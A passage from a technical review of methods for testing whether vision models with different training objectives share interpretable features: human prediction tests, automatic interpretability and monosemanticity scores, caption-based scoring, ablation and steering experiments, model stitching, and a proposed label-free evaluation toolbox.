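One result seems to support this. When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five most universal components, its overall similarity to the brain rose slightly. But measures of overall similarity depend mostly on the few dimensions that vary most. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found that the dimensions people's brains share span nearly four orders of magnitude in number, so a measure on which five components score at least as high as the full network must miss most of what brains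 represent.

The 162-model study gives some evidence against the strict version of the hypothesis. Models matched people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time using only the more universal half of their dimensions and 37% using only the less universal half, compared with 33% for guessing. However, the less universal half also includes moderately universal dimensions. Chen and Bonner don't think all networks are equally good models of the brain, because networks can differ in how fully and how well they learn the same universal dimensions.

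## Testing whether people recognise a shared feature

The people who rated dimensions from the 162 models only had to decide whether the top images had something in common. Asking people to predict which new images will activate a feature is a better test of whether they recognise its concept.

### Why top images and heatmaps are weak evidence

Papers usually illustrate a feature with a row of the images that activate it most. If a feature fires on 500 of 50,000 images, the top nine are less than 2% of those 500, and the other 491 may show something else. Nine similar images also tend to have several things in common, so a viewer can easily misjudge which of them the feature responds to. In *Rosetta Neurons*, for example, neurons that seemed to respond to hats turned out to respond to red.

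A heatmap also shows where a feature is active, but those locations aren't always meaningful. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) took two crops of each photograph, the second shifted one patch across and one patch down, and compared a feature's heatmaps where the crops overlap. The pixels there are the same, so a feature that detects something in them should stay in place. They measured movement with the earth mover's distance, the average distance activation must move to turn one heatmap into the other.

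In a CLIP encoder with a 24-by-24 grid of patches, one SAE feature's activation moved by about half a patch and another's by more than ten patches. Across three CLIP encoders, Ro and colleagues classified 15% to 32% of features as unstable. These features respond mostly at the few patch positions that collect information about the whole image, so a heatmap shows little about what they detect. Two models could share such a feature and still show no patch-by-patch correlation, which is a reason to compare whole-image activations as well.

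### Asking people to predict activations

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stronger test. A participant sees nine reference images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant also sees two new photographs and has to pick the one that activates the neuron strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

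The neurons came from InceptionV1, trained on class names. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images made by activation maximisation. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as exactly this kind of gain:

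usefulness = P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation).

By that measure, the gain was about 42 percentage points with photographs and about 32 with synthetic images. With a single reference photograph, accuracy was 73%. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't, and results for neurons hand-picked as interpretable were only slightly better than for random ones. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, but they suggest that the test doesn't need experts or hand-picked neurons.

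*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on 767 neurons from seven classifiers and two CLIP models, with about 30 crowd workers per neuron. With photographs as references, all nine models scored about 80%, and most differences between them were not significant. Training on captions made no clear difference to the average, but it may have changed where the recognisable neurons are, since the scores of both CLIP models depended strongly on layer depth. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets makes later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. The study included no masked autoencoder, no generator and no model trained on images alone, so the test has not yet covered most of the objectives in question.

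The scores also depended on using extreme images. For a ResNet-50 classifier and a CLIP ResNet-50, the team repeated the test with new photographs from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very top. These photographs still activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to 50%. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Neurons that scored well with the most extreme images didn't necessarily score well with the others. So people seem to recognise what a neuron responds to only in the images that activate it most. Superposition is one possible reason, because a weak activation may come from any of the features that share the neuron. SAE features might be easier to recognise at weaker activations, but they would need the same test.

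Even a high score can mislead in two ways. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars will have both among its reference images, and a participant can match a new cat to the cats even though the neuron doesn't respond to a single concept. Participants can also pass easily with only a vague idea of the feature. Someone who thinks a fur detector responds to dogs will correctly choose a dog over an aeroplane. A harder version would pair the right photograph with a similar one that doesn't activate the feature, such as a short-haired dog.

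About 30 answers per feature are enough to detect recognition but not to measure it precisely. A feature needs 20 correct answers out of 30 to beat guessing at the 5% level, and a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Among 100 features that nobody can recognise, about five would pass by chance.

The test for a shared feature can also span two models. Participants would study images that activate the feature in DINOv2, then choose between new photographs selected using the matching feature in SigLIP. If they do as well as with photographs selected using the DINOv2 feature, both features respond to the concept they recognised. The new photographs should include some that produce only moderate activations, because two features can respond most strongly to the same images but differ on the rest.

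### Replacing people with an image-similarity model

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on the roughly 7,000 neurons of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore automates the same test using DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

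Let E⁺ be the reference images that activate a neuron strongly, E⁻ those that activate it least, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new photographs. The program computes

Δ(q) = (average similarity of q to E⁺) − (average similarity of q to E⁻)

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability of choosing correctly, and the machine interpretability score is its average over 20 trials. The team set α using human scores for 5% of the neurons. The paper gives it as 0.16, but multiplying cosine similarities by 0.16 could never produce a score above about 0.66, and the reported scores reach 0.99. The 0.16 is therefore probably a divisor. In that case, if q⁺ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets and q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4, the difference in Δ is 0.4 and p is 0.92.

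The score correlated at 0.80 with the human scores of individual neurons, close to the 0.82 or so that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the human scores. The team also tested whether the score could predict new results. In two classifiers, they selected the 42 untested neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then tested 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring neurons, less well on random ones, and worst on the low-scoring ones.

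Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models and found that the neurons in more accurate classifiers tended to be less interpretable. All 835 models had at least some training on ImageNet classes, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of other objectives either.

The calculation uses no labels or captions, but it depends on a second vision model, DreamSim. DreamSim compares whole images, so it may miss a feature that responds to a small detail in otherwise different scenes. It also combines vision models trained in ways similar to CLIP, which might favour features that CLIP would group in the same way. The team validated the score on extreme images, so it may not predict what people understand about weaker activations.

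### The monosemanticity score

Pach and colleagues proposed the monosemanticity score in 2025 for features of vision SAEs. It rises when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compute it as

MS = Σ aᵢ aⱼ Sᵢⱼ / [n(n − 1)],

summing over all pairs of different images. Here aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j according to a second vision model. Unlike the prediction tests, it takes every activation into account, weak ones included.

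In this form, the score depends heavily on how often a feature fires. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 1% of the images and 0 on the rest, and the images it fires on are identical in content, so S is 1 for every pair of them. Only about one in 10,000 of all pairs contributes, so the score is about 0.0001. A feature that is fully active on every image doesn't distinguish between images, yet it scores the average similarity of the whole collection, which could easily be 0.2. Dividing by the sum of the weights aᵢaⱼ instead of the number of pairs would correct the rare feature's score, but the score of a feature that is always active would still need to be compared with the collection's average.

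The choice of second model matters too. So that no model scored its own features, Chiaburu and colleagues used a ViT classifier to score DINOv2's features, SigLIP to score the ViT's, and DINOv2 to score SigLIP's. Some models give any two photographs a higher similarity than others do, so the scores of features from different models aren't directly comparable. A feature with a clear concept can also score low if the second model doesn't capture that concept. For example, CLIP's feature for things people ride would score low with a model that gives photographs of a horse and a surfboard a low similarity.

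### Captioning images and predicting activations

Another approach puts the explanation into words. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), it began in 2023 with a method from OpenAI in which GPT-4 explained the neurons of a language model and then predicted their activations from the explanation. In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images:

1. Train an SAE on a vision model's patch vectors.
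2. Cut each image into a 4-by-4 grid, and have LLaVA, a model that takes images and text as input, describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Give Gemma, a language model, the captions and activations for five of the images that activate a feature most. Ask it what the active squares have in common.
4. Give Gemma this explanation and the captions of ten other images, five that activate the feature strongly and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
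5. Correlate the predicted and actual activations. The correlation is the feature's score.

The team tested DINOv2, a ViT classifier and SigLIP on three image collections (birds, 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech's object photographs), with three kinds of SAE. One kind uses matching pursuit, which picks entries one at a time, each time choosing the entry that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. For each combination, they scored up to 200 of the most active features. Averaged over the image collections, the results were:

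| SAE | Entries active per patch | Caption score: DINOv2 | ViT | SigLIP | Monosemanticity: DINOv2 | ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.008 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

SigLIP has the highest caption score with the ReLU SAE and the lowest with matching pursuit, so these results don't show which training objective produces the most recognisable features. The first two SAEs are also unusually dense. The TopK SAE keeps 20% of its 12,288 entries, or about 2,460 per patch, while Cornet and colleagues allowed only 32, so sparser SAEs may not score as low.

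Shuffling the captions as a control lowered the average score for one SAE from 0.35 to −0.01, which supports the method. But the score also depends on the language model. For that SAE, it ranged from 0.20 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter one, so a low score may mean only that the model's explanation of the feature was poor.

The comparison with people is much less conclusive. Participants studied two DINOv2 features, one for tree branches and one for water, and predicted activations on 20 new images. The team excluded five of the 21 participants because their explanations were vague or missing, and six images because the feature was inactive on them. On the other 14 images, Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87).

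This correlation is imprecise, and it compares images rather than features. It suggests that images on which people predict badly are also hard for Gemma. Showing that the caption score ranks features as people would requires many more than two features, including some that people can't recognise. Gemma also did better than the average participant on both features, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. A feature could therefore get a good caption score even if most people struggle to predict its activations.

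A caption of one square may not mention depth, an edge that continues into the next square, or a texture that has no name, so Gemma may have no evidence of a feature that depends on one of these. Its explanations used mostly generic words. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that shortcuts in public evaluation data can inflate scores for similar methods in language models, so a vision version should include a control such as the shuffled captions.

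### Why the automatic scores disagree

The caption score and the monosemanticity score are both supposed to measure interpretability, yet Chiaburu and colleagues found no agreement between them. The correlation is about −0.33, calculated from the published averages for all 27 combinations of model, images and SAE. The two scores can even lead to opposite conclusions about whether SAEs improve interpretability. In DINOv2's last layer, SAE features had a higher caption score than the model's own neurons (0.35 against 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 against 0.060).

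Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score can establish that features are interpretable. That seems right, but the disagreement probably comes partly from how the monosemanticity score treats rare features. In all nine combinations of model and image collection, the ReLU SAE had the highest monosemanticity score, followed by TopK and then matching pursuit, which is also their order from most to fewest active entries. Repeating the comparison with a score that doesn't depend on how often a feature fires would show how much disagreement remains.

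The scores also measure different things. A feature that responds to blue sky and blue cars may be easy to predict from captions that mention colour but get a low score from a similarity model that relies mostly on objects. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses one score for how clear the common theme of a feature's images is and another for whether the images contain several distinct themes. The second score could detect the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which passes the two-image test.

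Each method needs different information, and that largely determines what it misses:

| Method | Concept labels | Captions | Second vision model | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-image test with people | No | No | No | Whether a feature has several concepts |
| Machine interpretability score | No | No | Yes | Small details, and weaker activations |
| Monosemanticity score | No | No | Yes | Rare features, and concepts the second model ignores |
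| Caption-and-predict score | No | Yes | Yes, inside the captioner | Properties that captions leave out |

### Calibrating the scores on a small labelled set

Labels can help researchers choose between these scores without restricting the search to labelled concepts. Researchers could take a few thousand images with known attributes, find the features that clearly track one of those attributes, and check whether a label-free score rates those features highly. They would then apply the score to all the other features. A feature that matches no label might still represent a recognisable concept, so a missing label shouldn't count against it.

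One way to measure how well labels fit a representation is quantised reverse probing, which Laina, Asano and Vedaldi introduced in 2022. An ordinary probe predicts labels from a model's activations. A reverse probe first sorts the activations into clusters and then predicts an image's cluster from its labels. The score is the amount of uncertainty about the cluster that the labels remove:

information = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels),

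where H is uncertainty in bits. With 1,024 equally common clusters, H(cluster) is 10 bits. If the labels narrow an image down to 32 equally likely clusters, 5 bits remain and the score is 5 bits. A high score means that human labels explain much of how the model groups images, whereas an ordinary probe can succeed even if the labelled property is a minor part of the representation. The reverse probe can also test for combinations. If adding the label "red apple" improves the prediction beyond "red" and "apple" separately, the model probably groups red apples together. However, the score describes a whole set of clusters, so it can't replace a test of each feature.

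For individual SAE features, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compare the images on which a feature fires with the images that people have given an attribute. Their measure is F₁, which combines precision P (the share of the feature's images that have the attribute) and recall R (the share of the attribute's images on which the feature fires):

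F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

Because an SAE may split one concept over several features, the researchers let up to three features represent an attribute together. Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies. One feature fires on 60 of them, another fires on the other 40, and neither fires on anything else. The features' separate F₁ scores are 0.75 and 0.57, but their combined score is 1. A larger SAE has more features that could match an attribute by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

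A match could still come from something that accompanies the attribute, such as water behind a duck's webbed feet. To check this, Klotz and colleagues edited photographs so that only one attribute changed, for example turning a solid breast into a spotted one, or removed a single kind of object from a scene. They then tested whether the matched features switched on or off as expected:

alignment = (average change in features for the added attribute) − (average change in features for the removed one).

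The features together count as 1 if any of them fires and 0 otherwise, so a perfect result is 1 − (−1), or 2. In TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 entries, but their response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. The extra matches therefore seem to be mostly correlations with other things in the picture. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but their largest had 4,096 entries and they tested fairly few attributes, so this advice may not apply to a search for finer or unnamed concepts.

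The team also tested whether each score can distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one and from random activations. Both of their own scores could, but the monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, hardly changed, which is another reason not to rely on it alone. Any score meant to replace human judges should pass this test before researchers use it to compare training objectives.

### Are the recognisable features the shared ones?

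If two models learn the same concepts and each gives a concept its own neuron, then neurons that represent a clear concept should have close matches in other models. Zhou and Klindt (2026) derive this prediction in *Complete or Sparse* from a mathematical model of classification. They prove that, under certain conditions, each neuron in the best network represents exactly one of the factors that generate the images. These conditions include as many neurons as factors, non-negative activations, and a preference for small activations. Real networks don't meet them exactly, so the prediction needs testing.

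An October 2026 study tested whether neurons that are easier to interpret have closer matches in other models. It used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and four models: two convolutional classifiers (VGG-19 and ResNet-50), a ViT classifier and DINOv2. For each neuron, the study computed the machine interpretability score and the strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any neuron in another model. Matching each model's neurons to those in the three others gives twelve directed pairs. In all twelve, neurons with higher interpretability scores tended to have better matches. Six of the pairs involve DINOv2, which was trained without class labels, so the link isn't limited to models trained on class names. However, the twelve results aren't independent, and the study includes no caption-trained model, masked autoencoder or generator.

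The same pattern appeared, but more weakly, in three language models. The evidence from the visual cortex of two monkeys is inconclusive. The correlation between interpretability and matching was 0.16 (p = 0.099) across 110 neurons in one monkey and 0.14 (p = 0.31) across 58 neurons in the other. Neither is statistically significant, but detecting a correlation of 0.15 reliably would take about 350 neurons, so the experiment couldn't rule out a link of that size.

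The link is only a tendency, with exceptions in both directions. For example, Paulo and Belrose found interpretable features that appeared in only one training run, while the early layers of the 162 models had dimensions that were widely shared but rarely semantic.

The vision result may also be circular, because the interpretability score takes its image similarities from DreamSim, which is built from vision models. A neuron that groups images as most vision models do could get a high interpretability score and a good match, whether or not people recognise its concept. Human scores would avoid this problem, and they already exist for the 767 neurons that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested in 2023. Someone could record those neurons' activations, find their best matches in the other eight models, and check whether the neurons that people predicted well have better matches. Because two of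 the nine models are CLIP models, this would also test whether the link holds between models trained on class names and models trained on captions.

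## Testing whether the models use a shared feature

Two features can respond to the same images without detecting the same thing, because some things usually appear together. Suppose that 500 photographs in a collection of 10,000 show grass, 400 show cows and 380 show both. A grass detector in one model and a cow detector in another will correlate at 0.84. Shuffling the images won't reveal that the features differ, because the correlation is real. People shown the top images won't notice either, since nearly all of those images contain cows on grass. Something similar may explain why some models' synthetic images for the universal SAE's "brown grass" entry included birds.

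Even if both features do detect grass, one of the models may make no use of it. Three tests can help, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Show both models images that contain only one of the two properties.
2. Remove the feature from each model and compare what changes.
3. Put one model's version of the feature, or its removal, into the other model.

### Images that separate the two properties

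An image generator can produce cows on sand and fields without cows. Here are some invented activations:

| Image | Model A's feature | Model B's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cow on sand | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Grass, no cow | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sand, no cow | 0 | 0 |

Adding a cow raises A's feature by 0.05 on average and B's by 0.80. Replacing sand with grass raises A's by 0.85 and B's by 0.10. So A's feature detects grass and B's detects cows, although they agree perfectly on cows standing on grass.

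This test requires a guess about which properties to separate. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, make images without such a guess by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until one model's representation is almost the same as for a real photograph. Whatever that model ignores can stay random. They used these images to compare whole layers, but one could also check whether a matched feature in a second model still responds to them. If it doesn't, it may depend on something the first model ignores. The feature may also not respond because the images look so strange, so one would need to run the same check on a copy of the first model trained from another seed.

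### Removing the feature

Ablation removes a feature from a network. If a feature has activation z and direction d, it adds zd to the activation vector h. The researcher replaces h with h − zd at every patch and runs the remaining layers. For example, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2 and measured the effect on a small added network that labels each patch. The labels for patches without sand hardly changed.

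Removing almost any feature changes a model's output a little, so the effect of removing one feature should be compared with that of removing others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of language models, compares removing selected features with removing random features that are about equally active. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar control for video. Removing the 50 features most important to an action classifier lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random features gave 19.2%.

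A small effect from removing a feature doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that if several features represent the concept, the others may make up for the missing one. Researchers can remove the whole group of features, or raise the feature's activation, which is called steering. Ablation tests whether the feature is necessary for an effect, and steering tests whether it is sufficient. Steering has to go in the right direction. In a toy model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found a feature whose match pointed the opposite way. Steering along the match had a measured effect of exactly zero, because the model's output can't go below zero.

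*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) combines feature steering with images edited to turn a green traffic light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian. Among the features that responded most to an edit, those that became more active also tended to increase braking when the researchers raised their activation directly. This is good evidence that the driving model uses these features. A similar experiment on two models could test whether each uses its own feature from a matched pair.

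### What to measure without a classifier

The sand and video experiments measured effects through classifiers trained on labels, so they could detect only changes that matter for those labels. The driving model outputs braking directly, but an encoder such as DINOv2 outputs only vectors, which are hard to compare between models because their axes differ. Nearest neighbours and reconstructed pixels are easier to compare.

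To test the effect on nearest neighbours, one would find the ten images nearest to a photograph of a cow on grass, remove the feature from every image's representation, and find the ten nearest again. Cows on sand should move closer if the feature represented grass, and empty fields should move closer if it represented cows. If the same images move closer in both models, the two features probably have the same function.

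Counting how many neighbours change is less informative. Removing a feature has no effect on images where it is inactive, so two features that are active on the same images will also change neighbours on the same images. Comparing which new neighbours appear avoids this problem, provided they overlap more than they do after removing other features active on the same photograph.

For a masked autoencoder, one can keep the decoder, which researchers usually discard, and compare the pixels it predicts with and without the feature while hiding the same patches. For a generator, one can remove the feature, keep the random input fixed and see what disappears from the picture. Both measures are proposals, and their reliability for matched features isn't yet known.

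### Carrying a removal from one dictionary to another

In November 2026, Li tested whether matched features from two SAEs have the same effect when removed. Both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same encoder, so the effects are directly comparable. If δ is the change in the encoder's output after removing a feature, and δ′ the change after removing its match, the error is

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²,

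summed over images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match with no effect at all scores 1, and one with the right effect at half the strength just passes. The test uses no labels.

| Model and layer | Dictionary size | All matches that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% |

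Strong matches are again those with both cosine similarities above 0.7. No weak match passed in these settings. None of the 4,608 pairs that Li made by shuffling the matches passed either, so passing by accident must be rare. But at layer 6, about two in five strong matches failed even though both features came from the same model, so having similar directions doesn't guarantee that two features will pass.

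A check that requires less computation compares what the two features add to the activations at the layer, without running the later layers. It correctly predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In one of the exceptions, the features looked interchangeable at the layer (an error of 0.18) but not at the output (0.45), and this happened again on new images.

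Between two models, δ and δ′ have different axes, so a transfer needs another design. One option is to replace a feature's activation in model B with the value predicted from model A, and compare the resulting change in B's output with the change from removing the feature:

transfer = 1 − (squared change after replacement) / (squared change after removal).

The score is 1 if the replacement makes no difference and 0 if it does as much damage as removing the feature. Kondapaneni and colleagues used a similar replacement test, but it worked class by class, and their self-supervised models had been fine-tuned to name birds. No published study seems to have removed or transferred individual matched features between vision models trained with different objectives and measured the effect without labels.

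Such a transfer would still need images in which the properties appear separately. On ordinary photographs, a grass feature would be a good substitute for a cow feature because the two are usually active together.

### Why stitching succeeds too easily

An older method, now called model stitching, transfers whole layers. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trainable layer. Unmodified, AlexNet misclassified 43% of ImageNet photographs. The error stayed at 43% when they replaced its first layer with that of a network trained to recognise places, but rose to 65% when they replaced its first five. Replacing the same five layers with those of another ImageNet classifier raised the error to 50%. Early layers therefore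 seemed interchangeable and later ones more specialised.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, applied the method to models trained with different objectives. They attached the early layers of self-supervised ResNet-50s, including SimCLR and DINO, to the later layers of a classifier. Accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points, wherever they joined the networks. Untrained networks did much worse, especially when they supplied most of the layers. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks learn similar representations.

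An odd result appeared two years later. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that late layers also worked well when connected to much earlier ones, which should expect a different kind of input. Then Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed between models with nothing relevant in common:

- A network that had seen only plain coloured squares fed a network trained on grey handwritten digits. After the connecting layer had learned to turn each colour into a digit class, accuracy was 100%, compared with 99% for the digit network on digits.
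- An ImageNet network without its final classification layer fed the final layer of a network trained to recognise birdsong. The combination sorted ten classes of ImageNet photographs with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network scored 78% on birdsong. Joins after only the early layers did much worse, at 15% to 25%.
- Random vectors, grouped into one noisy cluster per class, reached 100% when fed into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier.

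Some simple algebra shows why. Let each column of C be the average vector that the first network produces for one class, and let each column of T be a vector that the second network assigns to the class it should output. The connecting layer needs a table of weights W with

WC = T.

A solution exists whenever the columns of C are linearly independent, which ten vectors of 512 numbers almost always are. The layer can then send "red" to "zero" and "green" to "one", whatever the clusters originally meant. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 had to be classified as an 8, and this worked well in the later layers. Stitching accuracy fell when they made the random clusters noisier, which supports the explanation. Bansal and colleagues' control, an untrained network, couldn't detect the problem because it fails for a different reason,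 which is that it doesn't separate the classes well.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends fitting the connecting layer to the second network's own activations instead of to labels. This is stricter but may not be enough. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a network on small photographs in which a coloured pixel revealed the class, and stitched it to a network trained without such pixels. Agreement in the deep layers was high even when they fitted the connecting layer to activations. When they trained that layer on images made from noise, which the first network couldn't distinguish from the originals, agreement fell to chance. With this last method, a SimCLR network agreed with an ordinary classifier less than a second classifier did, but more than the network that relied on coloured pixels did. This suggests that different objectives produce partly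 different features, although the main experiments used small networks and only ten classes.

### Maps that transfer and words that don't

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, also connected models with a single linear layer, but fitted it to CLIP's image vectors without labels. They chose W and b to minimise the average of ‖Wf(x) + b − c(x)‖² over ImageNet photographs, where f(x) is a model's vector for image x and c(x) is CLIP's. They could then search the other model's representations using text encoded by CLIP. With a self-supervised ResNet, the query "in a tree" found pictures of things in trees.

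This search is better evidence of shared information than label-based stitching, because the queries played no part in fitting the map. The map also carries more than class identity. For "red food", the top class was American lobster, and the lobster pictures that matched the query worst showed uncooked lobsters, which aren't red. But the search shows only that a weighted sum of the model's neurons can recover a property. The model may have no single feature for that property and may never use the information.

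Mapping from CLIP to other models worked less well. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's shorter vectors, so the asymmetry doesn't mean that CLIP lacks the other models' concepts.

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models*, reached an apparently opposite result. They taught new visual concepts to an image generator, an object detector and an image classifier by training only the vector for one new word each time. Across 4,800 such vectors for 40 concepts, words trained in one model did not work in the others.

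However, the team also found that a small change to the vector of any existing word could make a model generate, detect or classify an arbitrary concept. The trained vectors therefore probably relied on quirks of one model's text input rather than its ordinary representation of the concept, so their failure to transfer is weak evidence that the models have different visual concepts. This result is compatible with that of Moayeri and colleagues, who mapped vectors that the models compute from photographs in normal use.

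### Are shared features more important?

If models use shared features more than private ones, removing a shared feature should do more damage. Two studies seem to disagree about this. Thasarathan and colleagues found that the entries of their universal SAE that most often fire in all three models at once also tend to contribute most to the reconstructions. The correlation was 0.63 for all entries and 0.89 for those with at least 1,000 joint firings. Mahner and colleagues found almost no relation between a dimension's universality and its importance in their 162 models, with a correlation of 0.01 across all dimensions and a median of 0.08 within a model.

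Much of the first result could come from how often an entry fires. Thasarathan and colleagues define the importance, or energy, of entry k as

energy = ‖(average activation of k) × dₖ‖²,

where dₖ is its direction, and they measure sharing by the number of joint firings. Suppose two entries have directions of length 1 and an activation of 1 whenever they fire, and half the firings of each are joint:

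| Entry | Patches on which it fires | Joint firings per 100,000 patches | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1% | 500 | 0.0001 |
| Frequent | 10% | 5,000 | 0.01 |

The two entries are equally shared, but the more frequent one has ten times as many joint firings and a hundred times the energy. A dictionary of such entries would show a strong correlation even if sharing had nothing to do with importance. An entry that is equally active on every patch can also have high energy, although it can't help a model distinguish between images.

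Mahner and colleagues define a dimension's importance as the drop in explained variance when it is missing from the reconstruction of a model's table of image similarities. Their universality score doesn't count firings, and it corrects for the overlap that dense dimensions have by chance. They measured which dimensions help to rebuild similarities between whole images, while the other study measured which entries help to rebuild patch activations, so both results could be right. Neither study removed anything from a running network, so neither measured what the models use.

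Li's results give some support for a link between reliability and importance. For all five SAEs in DINOv2's layer 6, the features whose removal carried over to the other four SAEs accounted for more of the layer's variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. The same was true for four of five SAEs in SigLIP, but for only one of five with the smaller DINOv2 dictionary. However, these features recur between dictionaries of one model rather than between models, and the comparison doesn't control for how often they fire.

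A better test would remove features from a middle layer, so that later layers have a chance to use them:

1. Train separate SAEs on several models with different objectives.
2. Score each feature by its best correlation in the other models, relative to its own stability ceiling.
3. Pair each widely shared feature with a reliable but poorly shared one from the same model that fires equally often and adds vectors of about the same length.
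4. Remove each feature in turn and measure the change in the model's final output.

If removing the shared features changes the output more, the models rely on them more, and how often the features fire can't be the reason. If removing either group has the same effect, the correlation in the universal SAE study probably reflects how often entries fire. Recalculating that correlation among entries that fire about equally often would be a quicker first check and needs no new training.

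## What a toolbox for label-free testing needs

Researchers have built most of the tests for shared features, but running them all on the same models would mean combining code from several groups and writing some of the controls from scratch. A complete toolbox would need eight components, each with a check it should pass before use.

| Component | Input | Output | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
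| Activation store | Models, images, layers | Activations for every patch, with its image and position | A small bright square on a grey image changes first-layer activations most in the same grid cell for every model |
| Overall similarity | Two models' activations | A calibrated score | Pairs of random-noise models score above 0 in at most 5% of runs |
| Feature extractor | One model's activations at one layer | Each feature's activation on every patch | It recovers features that the researcher planted in artificial activations |
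| Matcher | Two models' feature activations | Each feature's best partners and their scores | Given a set of features and a copy in scrambled order, it pairs each feature with its copy |
| Baselines and ceilings | The complete analysis | A chance threshold and a stability ceiling for each feature | Two unrelated artificial models produce no more matches than the stated false-match rate |
| Recognition test | Images that activate a feature | The share of correct predictions | People pass with an obvious feature, such as redness, and score about 50% with randomly chosen images |
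| Intervention | A model, a feature and images | The change in the model's output | Removing an SAE feature changes nothing on images where it is inactive |
| Label record | Every dataset, model and tool in the analysis | The labels that each one used | The matches stay the same after someone deletes all the label files |

The store should keep each model's activations on the model's own grid. It also has to record which image, and which video if any, each patch came from, because the shuffles depend on that information.

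Neurons, NMF, SAEs and joint dictionaries can all produce a table with a row for each patch and a column for each feature. If every extractor uses that format, any matching rule will work with any extractor, and researchers can check whether a result depends on which ones they chose. But three extractors and three matching rules give nine combinations, so researchers should pick one as the main analysis before they see any results, and use the others as checks.

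For each match, the toolbox should show the images on which the two features disagree most. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that two concepts can have the same top images but unrelated strengths on the rest. This is especially likely with regression, because minimising squared error gives the largest values the most influence. RSVC therefore displays the patches where the predicted strength is much too high or too low.

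Setting chance thresholds for individual features takes many more shuffles than setting one for an overall score. With K shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), or about 0.005 for the usual 200. Keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% across 6,144 features requires p-values of about 0.000008, and so about 123,000 shuffles.

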